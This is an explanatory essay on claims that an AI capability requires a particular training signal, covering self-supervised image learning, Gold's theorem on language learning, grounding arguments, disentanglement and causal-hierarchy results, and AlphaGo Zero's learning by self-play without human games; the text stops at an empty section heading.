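# The track record of claims that an AI capability requires a particular training signal

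## What a training signal is and what it means to call one necessary

A machine-learning system begins as a program with many adjustable values, and training changes those values until the program does something useful. The training signal is the information used to decide how to change the values, such as a label attached to a photograph, a recording of a person doing the task, the next word of a text, or a score in a game. Researchers have often argued that some capability depends on one particular signal, for example that a machine could not learn to translate without translated sentences, or understand words without a body. A requirement claim is a claim that no system will gain a given capability without a given training signal or built-in structure.

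Some claims that a capability requires a particular training signal have clearly failed. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without imitating any human games. Other claims have never been properly tested. The question of which signals are necessary has become more pressing because some forecasters expect the supply of human-written text to run out, which would matter a great deal if nothing could replace it.

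### Cats from labels, from raw images and from reward

To train a network to recognise cats by supervised learning, people first label each photograph "cat" or "no cat". The network guesses the label, and an algorithm compares the guess with the person's label and moves each of the network's adjustable values slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. ImageNet, the standard test collection, has about 1.28 million photographs in roughly 1,000 categories. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, names the right category 76.6% of the time after training on all the ImageNet labels.

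Self-supervised learning replaces the labels with a prediction task whose answers come from the raw data. In Chen and colleagues' method, a program makes two versions of each photograph by cropping and recolouring it at random. The network learns to give similar outputs for two versions of the same photograph and dissimilar outputs for versions of different photographs. Although nobody tells the network what any picture shows, the numbers it computes from each picture, called features, are similar for pictures of similar things.

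In an early demonstration, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) set out to contradict what they called a "widely-held intuition" that a face detector needs images labelled as faces. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network to compress and reconstruct the frames. They then used a labelled test set to find which of its artificial neurons best detected cat faces. The best one separated cat faces from other pictures with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no" every time. The detector was poor by later standards, but it showed that one could arise without labelled training images. By 2025, label-free training had reached the level at which ImageNet scores had plateaued, as *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) shows.

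When a network is trained with reward, it guesses and receives only "right" or "wrong" in response. This is the simplest form of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error to obtain more reward. If the only choices are "cat" and "no cat", this feedback is exactly as informative as a label, because "wrong" means the other answer is correct. With 1,000 categories, "wrong" rules out one and leaves 999. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) describes a simple method in which the learner guesses, keeps the pictures it guessed correctly, and trains on them as if they had come with labels. Random guesses are right about once in a thousand tries, so the learner needs about a thousand times as many pictures as it would with labels.

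*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) considers tasks with *k* categories where some available rule is always right. It proves that a learner told only "right" or "wrong" need make at most 8*k* log *k* times as many mistakes as a learner given the labels, and that for some tasks it must make at least (*k* − 1)/2 times as many. For 1,000 categories, those limits are roughly 55,000 and 500. They apply to mistakes and not to computing time, but they give an exact case of a signal that a learner can do without if it is allowed more mistakes.

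Modern language models go through several stages of training. The first, pretraining, is self-supervised. The model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Developers then usually train it to imitate demonstrations, which are questions with suitable answers for a chatbot, or recordings of a person doing the task for a robot. RL typically follows. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches the known one, software passes a test or a formal proof is valid. A reward from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. A system that plays games can also gather its own experience by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play.

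### Why bodies and built-in symbols belong here

Two long-running arguments about AI start from the judgement that the available training signal, usually text, is not enough. Advocates of embodiment argue that a system cannot understand words unless it perceives and acts, because only perception and action give it grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. They want to add a signal. Advocates of built-in structure argue that a system cannot reason or use grammar unless its designers build in symbols and rules, which would give the learner beforehand what the signal cannot teach it.

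Linguists have developed the second argument most fully. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. The rule "move the first *is*" works for shorter sentences, but children do not seem to adopt it. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) explains how Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that learners prefer rules about sentence structure to equally simple rules about word order, and that this preference must be innate because the raw input favours neither. The premise about raw input is a claim about a training signal. Critics dispute this premise, replying that other sentences in the language supply indirect evidence for structure.

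Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, observe that arguments for a rich innate endowment generally rely on the claim that the input is insufficient. They also list sensory and motor experience and interaction with others among the advantages that children have over text-trained models, which brings embodiment into the same debate. Every network's architecture favours some patterns over others before training, though *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) notes that these biases differ from the ones linguists have traditionally proposed. An experiment can therefore show that a network doesn't need a particular built-in principle, but not that it needs none.

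### Three strengths of claim

A requirement claim has the form of a universal statement: for every system, if it has the capability, it received the signal. One system with the capability and without the signal is enough to refute that. People who make such claims, however, often leave open how strong a claim they intend. Fix some standard of performance, and let *W* be the lowest cost of reaching it with the signal and *V* the lowest cost without, counting data, computing and money. The claim might then be any of these:

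- The capability is impossible in principle without the signal (*V* is infinite).
- It is impossible at any realistic budget (*V* is finite but more than anyone could spend).
- It is merely dearer without the signal (*V* is greater than *W*).

A single system that acquires a capability without a training signal refutes the claim that the signal is necessary in principle. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) quotes a claim that one successful network would refute, the prediction that any artificial learner without prior knowledge of syntax "must fail" to judge sentences as accurately as people do.

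The same success also counts against the budget claim, but only for budgets of that size. For language, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the in-principle claim about grammar from the weaker claim that the input children receive is too limited for them to learn it without innate knowledge. Language models offer what the paper calls an "existence proof" against the in-principle claim. They are much weaker evidence against the claim about children, because the most effective models of 2022 were trained on about a thousand times as many words as a typical child hears, by Warstadt and Bowman's estimate.

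Repeated success in learning a capability without the signal doesn't refute the claim that learning it that way takes more resources. Testing that claim requires measuring both *V* and *W* on the same task to the same standard, and most well-known demonstrations report only one of the two.

Much of the evidence on whether a signal is necessary comes from removal experiments, in which researchers train a system without the signal and see whether the capability still appears. Warstadt and Bowman argue that success in such an experiment is more informative than failure. A system may fail because it lacked the signal, because the network was too small, or because it lacked some other ingredient that nobody thought to supply. Success is also limited as evidence, because a learner that can manage without something may still use it when it is available. For example, people might be born with grammatical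 knowledge that they could eventually have learned.

### Signals that return by another route

Removing labels does not always remove the information in them. An indirect signal is supposedly removed information that reaches the system some other way. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that when a cat sits in the middle of the frame, a photographer chose to put it there and a dataset maker chose to keep the picture. Those choices help the learner directly, and *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains how. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object near the centre, so two random crops of a photograph nearly always contain parts of the same object, and a network that learns to match the crops is learning to match objects.

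Le and colleagues had already criticized an earlier face detector, which also used no labels, for learning from aligned pictures of one chosen category. They considered building a dataset this way a form of supervision. Their own frames came from random videos, which involved much weaker human selection, though people had still pointed the cameras.

*DINOv3* gives a rough measure of how much selecting the training images helps. Siméoni and colleagues drew on about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, balanced them by visual content, and added images that resembled those in existing research datasets. Batches of ImageNet photographs, without their labels, made up 10% of training. In a shorter comparison run, features learned from the unfiltered pool scored 84.8% on ImageNet, against 87.2% for the selected mixture. The gap was much wider on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal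 species, at 70.1% against 87.0%. So this indirect signal helped a little with ordinary objects and a lot with fine distinctions between species. The unfiltered pool also reflected human selection, since people had chosen which pictures to post.

Text raises the same difficulty on a bigger scale. PaLM, a Google language model, learned to translate although nobody had set out to give it translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) found more than 30 million translation pairs in PaLM's training text. PaLM therefore shows that translation doesn't require a purpose-built collection of paired sentences, but it is poor evidence that a machine can learn to translate without translations in its training data.

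### Learning a capability and drawing it out

Few systems use no labels at all, but a system that uses a few can still get most of its capability from unlabelled data. Chen and colleagues kept the labels on only 1% of ImageNet, fewer than 13 pictures for each of its thousand categories. A ResNet-50 trained on those labelled pictures alone reached 12.3% accuracy. The same network reached 57.9% when it was first trained on all the images without labels and then fine-tuned on the same 1% with labels. The labelled pictures taught the network little on their own, so most of the capability must have come from the unlabelled images.

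A stricter version freezes the features and fits only a linear classifier, which adds up the features with a different set of weights for each category. Such a classifier cannot draw distinctions that the features do not already carry. Chen and colleagues got 71.7% this way using all the labels, not far below the 76.6% of a network trained entirely on labels.

Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, offers an explanation of why a few labels can be enough. If we link any two pictures that could plausibly be altered versions of the same original, the collection falls into clumps. If each clump contains only one kind of object, labels are needed mainly to name the clumps. Oberman proves that the expected error on the unlabelled pictures is at most *C*/*n* + *R*, where *n* is the number of labels, *C* grows with the number of clumps,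 and *R* measures how often the links join pictures of different kinds. In ordinary supervised learning, the term corresponding to *C*/*n* shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many labels instead of twice as many. The result assumes that the clumps are roughly equal in size, which may not be true of real photographs.

Language models show the same pattern. A base model given "What is 2 + 2?" might continue with "4" or with "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show which sort of answer the user wants. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of information. If a model already holds 1,024 candidate rules and a single example fits only one of them, that example removes ten bits of uncertainty, even though a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average. The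 paper distinguishes eliciting a capability, which can take very little data, from teaching one, which takes more.

The type of training does not reveal whether it drew out an existing capability or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that imitation does the first and RL the second, since either method may mostly change how likely the model is to produce behaviours already within its reach. In *TTRV*, Singh, Marjit and colleagues (2025) used RL to improve a model's object recognition, with a reward based largely on how often the model gave each answer. This is a clear case of RL drawing out a capability, because no correct answers were supplied at this stage and most of the ability must therefore have come from earlier training.

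### Four verdicts

The distinctions above yield four possible verdicts on a requirement claim.

- Refuted. Some system has gained the capability without the signal, and there is no sign that the same information came in by another route.
- Refuted, but with an indirect signal present. The claim that a cat detector needs cat labels belongs here. The labels were absent while the network learned, but people had chosen what to film.
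- Wrong about possibility, but right about cost or about fitting in with people. Learning 1,000 categories from "right" and "wrong" is possible and can be very expensive. Fitting in is a separate matter: a network may group cats together unaided, but the English word for the group is a convention, and it has to get that from people.
- Still standing. Nobody has shown the capability without the signal. Some claims in this class have survived serious attempts to break them and others have merely gone untested, so the verdict by itself is weak evidence that a claim is true.

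## Proofs and thought experiments that a signal is necessary

Some claims that a training signal is necessary rest on argument rather than experiment. Most of these arguments describe two situations that would give a learner the same training data but call for different answers. If no amount of that data would let the learner distinguish the situations, it needs either another signal or a built-in assumption. A valid argument of this kind supports the strongest form of the claim, that learning without the signal is impossible in principle. It applies to a real system only if the system's data are that ambiguous.

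### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language from correct sentences alone, with no sentences marked as wrong. He treated a language as a set of strings. The learner starts with a collection of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It then receives a text, which is an endless sequence containing every sentence of the target at least once, in any order, and no other sentences. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. To succeed, it must eventually reach the right guess and never change it, for every candidate language and every possible text of that language.

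Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a simple general proof that this is often impossible. To see how it works, suppose that the only sentences are "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. If every candidate language is finite, the learner can always guess exactly the set of sentences it has seen so far. Once every sentence of the target has appeared, that guess is right and stays right. Now add one infinite language, containing every string of a's, to the collection. Take any learner that can learn all the finite languages. We can build a text that defeats it:

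1. Repeat "a" until the learner guesses the language {a}. It must do so eventually, because an endless run of "a" is a text for {a}.
2. Repeat "aa" until it guesses {a, aa}. Again it must, because the sequence so far, followed by "aa" forever, is a text for {a, aa}.
3. Repeat "aaa" until it guesses {a, aa, aaa}, and carry on in the same way without end.

The finished sequence contains every string of a's, so it is a text for the infinite language. But the learner never settles on a language, because it changes its guess infinitely often. So no learner can learn both all the finite languages and the infinite one.

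The proof works because any finite stretch of a text for the infinite language could also be the start of a text for a finite one. Guessing the infinite language early doesn't help the learner, because if the true language is finite, no correct sentence will ever contradict that guess. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that a collection is learnable in Gold's sense if and only if each language in it has a finite set of telltale sentences, such that no smaller candidate inside that language contains them all. The infinite language has no telltale set, because any finite set of its sentences is itself a candidate.

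Gold showed that a learner told which strings are correct and which are incorrect can identify even the context-sensitive languages, a very broad class, but a learner given only correct strings cannot identify even the much simpler finite-state languages (summarized in Horning, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, 1969). Children seem to get few corrections and to ignore most of those they get, so many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as evidence that children are born with restrictions on which languages they will consider.

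Johnson shows that both sides of that debate often misread the theorem. Any single language is learnable on its own, since a learner could guess that language every time. Whether a set of candidate languages is learnable depends on how they nest inside one another, not on how complex their grammars are. A built-in preference for simple grammars does not let a learner escape this result, because the proof covers every possible learner.

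### Dropping the demand for success on every text

Gold required success on every text, including texts designed to exploit a particular learner's weaknesses. Ordinary speakers do not choose their sentences that way. Gold also proved that restricting the texts can reverse the result. If a sufficiently simple kind of program generates the text, a learner can identify any language whose sentences a computer could list. Roughly, the learner goes through the possible programs in order and guesses the first whose output matches the text so far.

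Horning's restriction was more natural. He assumed that a language produces sentences with fixed probabilities, each drawn independently of the others. After seeing a sample *S*, his learner picks the grammar *G* with the highest value of

*P*(*G*) × *P*(*S* | *G*),

where *P*(*G*) is the grammar's initial probability, usually higher for simpler grammars, and *P*(*S* | *G*) is the probability that the grammar would produce that sample. Suppose a grammar for the infinite language produces "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, and so on. It would produce a hundred "a"s in a row with probability 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, whereas a grammar for {a} does so with certainty. Unless the initial probabilities were absurdly lopsided, the learner will choose {a}. The absence of "aa" has become evidence against it, without anyone having said that "aa" is wrong.

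Horning proved that the probability of guessing anything but the best grammar falls towards zero as the sample grows. Texts that would mislead the learner still exist, but together they have a negligible probability. The proof assumes that sentences are drawn independently, which Horning called "the really strong condition", and he accepted that some applications violate it. The method was also slow, because the number of grammars to consider grows exponentially with their complexity. Horning had to rule out unsuitable grammars in advance to infer even quite small ones within a few minutes on a 1960s mainframe.

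Sentences in a real conversation depend on what came before, so Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, dropped the independence assumption and required only that some computer program, supplied with random coin flips, could have produced the text. Their ideal learner considers every program that would reproduce the text so far, gives a program of *n* bits the weight 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, and predicts what comes next by a weighted vote. By a theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978, the expected squared errors in its predicted probabilities add up to a finite total over the whole endless text, so the errors must shrink toward zero. The limit on that total is proportional to the length of the shortest program that describes the true source.

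Chater and Vitányi extended this result from prediction to judging whether sentences are grammatical and producing new ones. A child who has heard "went" thousands of times can conclude that "goed" is not English, because otherwise somebody would probably have said it. That inference is unsafe in Gold's setting, where a legitimate text could contain a billion uses of "went" before the first "goed". Johnson argues that the absence of a sentence cannot help Gold's learner, and he is right about learners that must succeed on every text. This is compatible with Chater and Vitányi's result, which holds for learners that need to succeed only on texts from a computable source.

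Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that the ideal learner shows little about real ones. No computer can carry out its calculations exactly, and the proof sets no limit on how much text it may need, whereas children hear at most about ten million words a year. Kodner and colleagues know of no method for learning all computable languages that doesn't need infeasible amounts of time and data, and they conclude that a practical learner must consider a restricted set of possibilities. Chater and Vitányi had already acknowledged the gap between their learner and a child. The objection is a good one against the view that the positive theorem settles how children learn, but it doesn't show that the restrictions must concern grammar. A general preference for short descriptions or the architecture of a network also restricts what a learner will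 conclude. It is therefore wrong to claim that learning a language from ordinary text without corrections is impossible in principle. Experiments are needed to test the claim that it is impossible with realistic amounts of data.

A language model also has an easier task than the one Gold set, because it has to produce acceptable sentences but need not identify the language they come from. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that, for any collection of infinite languages that can be put in a list, some learner will eventually produce only new, valid sentences on every text, even one chosen to mislead it. Suppose one candidate language contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length. A learner that has seen only even-length strings cannot be sure which language they come from, but it can keep producing new even-length strings,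 which are valid in both languages.

*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the validity of the sentences, not how much of the language they represent. *Language Generation* (2025) adds that the number of examples needed can be exponentially large even when the number of candidates is finite.

### A dictionary and an octopus

Arguments for embodiment concern meaning, where the ambiguity is harder to state precisely. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters, which he compared to being on a merry-go-round. The crucial step, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes it, is that symbols cannot all get their meanings from other symbols, so some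 must connect to the world in another way.

Harnad's solution was to ground a basic set of words in the senses, through stored sensory impressions and learned categories of things. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he thought the rest of the language could come from combining these words. So even on his account, most words need no sensory signal of their own. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and hoped that combining such programs with neural networks would solve the problem.

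His conclusion is hard to test because it concerns whether symbols mean anything to the system itself, apart from what people read into them. A machine could conceivably answer every question correctly even if its symbols meant nothing to it. A removal experiment measures what a system can do, so it could not show whether he is right.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across and which concern something outside language. A language model trained only to predict strings receives the expressions but not the intents. The paper concludes that such a model cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it is trained on.

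Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies and eventually cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can only send back vague praise. When A is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but the argument is about systems trained only on text, and developers have also trained these chatbots on human ratings and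 often on pictures.

The argument combines a definition with a prediction. If meaning requires a link to something outside language, a system that has only strings lacks meaning by definition, however well it talks. The prediction is that such a system would also talk badly in a demanding enough conversation. Bender and Koller support this by arguing that because people keep finding new things to say, the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. That step is weak, because a learner can handle new cases by finding general patterns, as Horning's learner does with infinitely many sentences.

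People also wrote the text in response to the world, so it contains an indirect signal about the world. If a text states the distances between many towns, a reader who has visited none of them can reconstruct the shape of the map, but still could not point to one of the towns from a hilltop. The octopus argument holds up best for tasks like pointing. Bender and Koller's own example is a model that has learned from text and from unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must say which part of a photograph is "cute".

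Bender and Koller discuss two cases that weaken the prediction. They had argued that a model trained on Java programs, without inputs or outputs, could not learn to run them. Colleagues pointed out that public code contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner might recover the meaning of the code from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognize them. They also accepted that machine translation learned without paired sentences would seem to contradict their conclusion if it became as accurate as supervised translation. They answered that accurate translation might not require understanding. This preserves the definition but removes translation from the capabilities that would need grounding.

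### How much meaning text can reveal

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) addresses a precise question raised by the example of unit tests. Suppose a learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, as a line of code might assert that "2 + 2" equals "4". Can it then sort all expressions by meaning without ever seeing the values?

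If each expression's value is the same in every context, a learner can give expressions that mean the same thing the same representation. For each expression, the learner goes through a list of all expressions and uses the first one with an equal value to represent the meaning. The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself.

This method fails for variables and pronouns, because their values change with context. Two expressions then mean the same only if they agree in every context, and there may be infinitely many. A procedure that finishes can check only finitely many, so it might miss one where the expressions differ. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved that for some classes of language no algorithm can solve the problem. Like Gold's, their proof depends on requiring an exact answer in the worst case. A learner that tested many typical contexts could still be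 right about nearly all the expressions people use. On the other hand, the set-up favours the learner by letting it request far more explicit assertions than real text contains.

Ordinary text may also reveal meaning through what people leave out. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen assumed that writers try to be informative and avoid wasting words. If sentence *x* already implies sentence *y*, adding *y* after *x* is as pointless as saying *y* twice. They proved that, under this assumption, *x* entails *y* exactly when

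*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, stop) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, stop).

Here *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text consists of *x* followed by *y*, and *p*(*x*, stop) is the probability that it ends after *x*. A model that had learned the probabilities of text perfectly would contain everything needed for this test, even if it had seen only language.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the approach on trained language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* A similar test detected entailment well above chance on many datasets, but it worked in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. They suggested that this was because people often repeat implied information when they explain something or draw a conclusion. The models had therefore picked up statistical traces of entailment, but the proof relied on a wrong assumption about how people write.

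### Separating the hidden factors of a picture

Suppose a program draws shapes, choosing the size and colour of each one independently at random, and a network sees only the pictures. Many researchers hoped that such a network could learn a disentangled representation, in which one number tracks size and another tracks colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that no method can guarantee such a representation without built-in assumptions about the model or the data.

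A rotation is enough to see why. Let *z*₁ stand for size and *z*₂ for colour, and suppose that each follows the standard bell curve. Now define

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

These two new numbers are also independent, and each follows the standard bell curve. Any picture made from a size and a colour can also be described as made from *u*₁ and *u*₂, so we cannot tell from the collection of pictures which pair the program used. Yet changing *u*₁ alone alters both size and colour. For factors with other continuous distributions, we can stretch each one into a bell curve, rotate, and stretch back, which creates the same ambiguity.

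Locatello, Bauer and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. In line with the theorem, the random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no dependable way to pick out the well-separated models without labels.

The proof assumes that the factors may combine in any way, so it does not apply to a learner that has more information. If the data are weighted sums of the factors, and at most one factor follows a bell curve, independent component analysis can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello et al., 2020) found that labels on between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data were enough to select good models.

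The theorem concerns only whether each factor gets its own number, and numbers that mix factors can still be useful. In the example, (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 equals the size exactly, so a classifier that can add features could recover it. The theorem is therefore consistent with the finding by Chen and colleagues that simple classifiers work well on features learned without labels.

### Learning causes by watching

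The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges questions about causes on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung is about association, such as whether people who take a drug recover more often. The middle rung is about intervention, such as what would happen if we gave people the drug. The top rung is about counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every causal system, complete knowledge of one rung is not enough to answer some questions on the rungs above it. Exceptions exist, but a system picked at random from a continuous range of possibilities would have zero probability of being one.

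In one thought experiment, two lights always match, and each is on half the time. The left light may switch at random while the right one copies it, or the reverse. Someone who only watches will see the same thing in both cases. But if we force the left light on, the right one always comes on in the first case and comes on only half the time in the second.

Experimental results also cannot settle every question on the top rung, which concerns what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, although they imply opposite answers to whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

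The theorem leaves open whether a language model, which only reads, can learn about causes, because it assumes a learner with nothing but data from the lower rung. Pearl's methods show how assumptions about which variables influence which can sometimes turn observations into conclusions about interventions. Text also contains reports of experiments, instructions and explanations, so a language model receives information from higher rungs too.

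Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied further in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* by distinguishing between learning a particular causal fact and learning how to discover one. Their agents learned by imitating records of an expert who experimented on a system of variables and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents could act only at test time, when they experimented on new systems and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Language models could also apply such strategies when the prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

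This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agents obtained the missing information by intervening at test time. It refutes the stronger claim that a system must intervene during training. However, the training data included the experts' interventions, so the study does not show that an agent could learn to experiment from data that contains no experiments.

### When a theorem applies to a real learner

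Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Kurt Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator could work out every truth of arithmetic. The proof is correct, but it has never been a problem for people who make calculators, because the problematic statements do not come up in normal use. In Johnson's view, the texts that make every learner fail are similarly unlike anything a child hears. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) makes the same criticism of negative results about language learning, which often depend on samples "precisely designed to mislead any putative learner".

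Some of the ambiguities are more realistic. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, hospital records may show that people who take it die more often, even if it helps them. The causal hierarchy theorem describes this situation quite well, since more records of the same kind will not correct the error. A learner needs a trial, a record of how sick the patients were, or some other knowledge of how the doctors chose.

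Even where a theorem applies, it shows only that the learner lacks some information, and there is usually more than one way to supply it. Corrections would solve Gold's problem, but so would a step-by-step record of how a machine checks each sentence, according to a 2026 proof by Peng and colleagues that *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes. Reasonable assumptions about probability would solve it with no extra signal. To use one of these theorems to argue that a real system needs a particular signal, one has to show both that the system's data lack the necessary information and that only that signal could supply it.

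## Experiments without human examples in games and driving

For most capabilities, nobody has proved which training signals are necessary, so researchers have to remove one and see what happens. Games suit this kind of experiment because the rules determine who wins. Developers can reward a program based on the result of each game it plays, so they can leave out human games and still tell good play from bad.

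### What AlphaGo took from human games

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board when it defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned in three stages.

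AlphaGo's training began with a network that learned to predict human moves in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The network then improved by playing earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it beat the version trained only on human moves in more than 80% of games. Finally, a separate network learned to estimate which side would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a search through possible continuations.

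There were too few human games for the last stage, training the network that judges positions. When DeepMind trained it on them, it memorised who had won, and its error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind replaced them with 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the two errors became almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The network trained to imitate human games was still better at suggesting moves to the search than the stronger network trained by RL. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

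The paper's stated reason for starting with human moves is that they allow "fast, efficient learning", which is a point about efficiency. The belief that a program needed human games to master Go seems to have been a working assumption that researchers did not defend in print. It had some basis, since two earlier programs that learned Go by self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level. But a commenter in the forum thread *alpha go zero comments* remembered DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis talking about learning from self-play alone as early as the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The commenter had guessed that self-play alone would take longer, between three months and several years if learning from human games took about a month.

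### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

DeepMind had practical reasons to remove the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, point out that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. The program they were announcing used a single network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of the result, where +1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. The network starts with random values, so at first both outputs are meaningless. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop that works roughly as follows:

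1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play. At every step along a line it picks the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average estimate of the positions already explored beyond that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *p*/(1 + *N*), where *N* counts how often the search has tried the move, so it favours moves that look promising but remain little explored.
2. At the end of each line, the network estimates who is winning. If the game is over, the rules give the exact result instead.
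3. The program chooses its actual move according to how often the search tried each one. We can write these proportions as π.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, *z*, as +1 or −1.
5. An algorithm adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty for large values in the network. This brings *v* closer to the actual result and *p* closer to the proportions from the search.

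The loop then repeats with the new network. It works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, and the network learns to imitate those moves. As the network improves, so does the search that relies on it. The only outside information about good play comes from the rules, which determine where the stones can go and who has won.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. This human-trained network learned faster at first and remained better at predicting the moves and results of professional games, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. A network can therefore predict experts better and still play worse, so imitation accuracy can be a misleading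 measure of skill.

This experiment comes close to measuring how much training is needed with and without human games. According to Silver and colleagues, training by self-play took only a few hours longer than training on human games. Self-play required far more experience, but DeepMind could generate it quickly. In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games. At 150 moves each, that is over 700 million positions, compared with 30 million in the human collection used for AlphaGo. At 0.4 seconds per move, one machine playing one game at a time would have needed more than nine years to play those games.

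A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games and used hand-designed descriptions of the board. Either difference could have contributed to Master's loss, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of human examples.

Silver and colleagues list what people did supply. The program knew the rules, so it could work out the result of any sequence of moves. Its scoring system gave a definite result even when a game stopped early. The network's design matched the grid of the board, and training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. None of this is information about how people play, so the claim that superhuman Go requires human games is plainly refuted.

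DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, dropped the board rotations and reflections, which are not valid in chess or shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play with nearly the same method, and beat the leading chess and shogi programs, Stockfish and Elmo.

### When trial and error rarely finds the way

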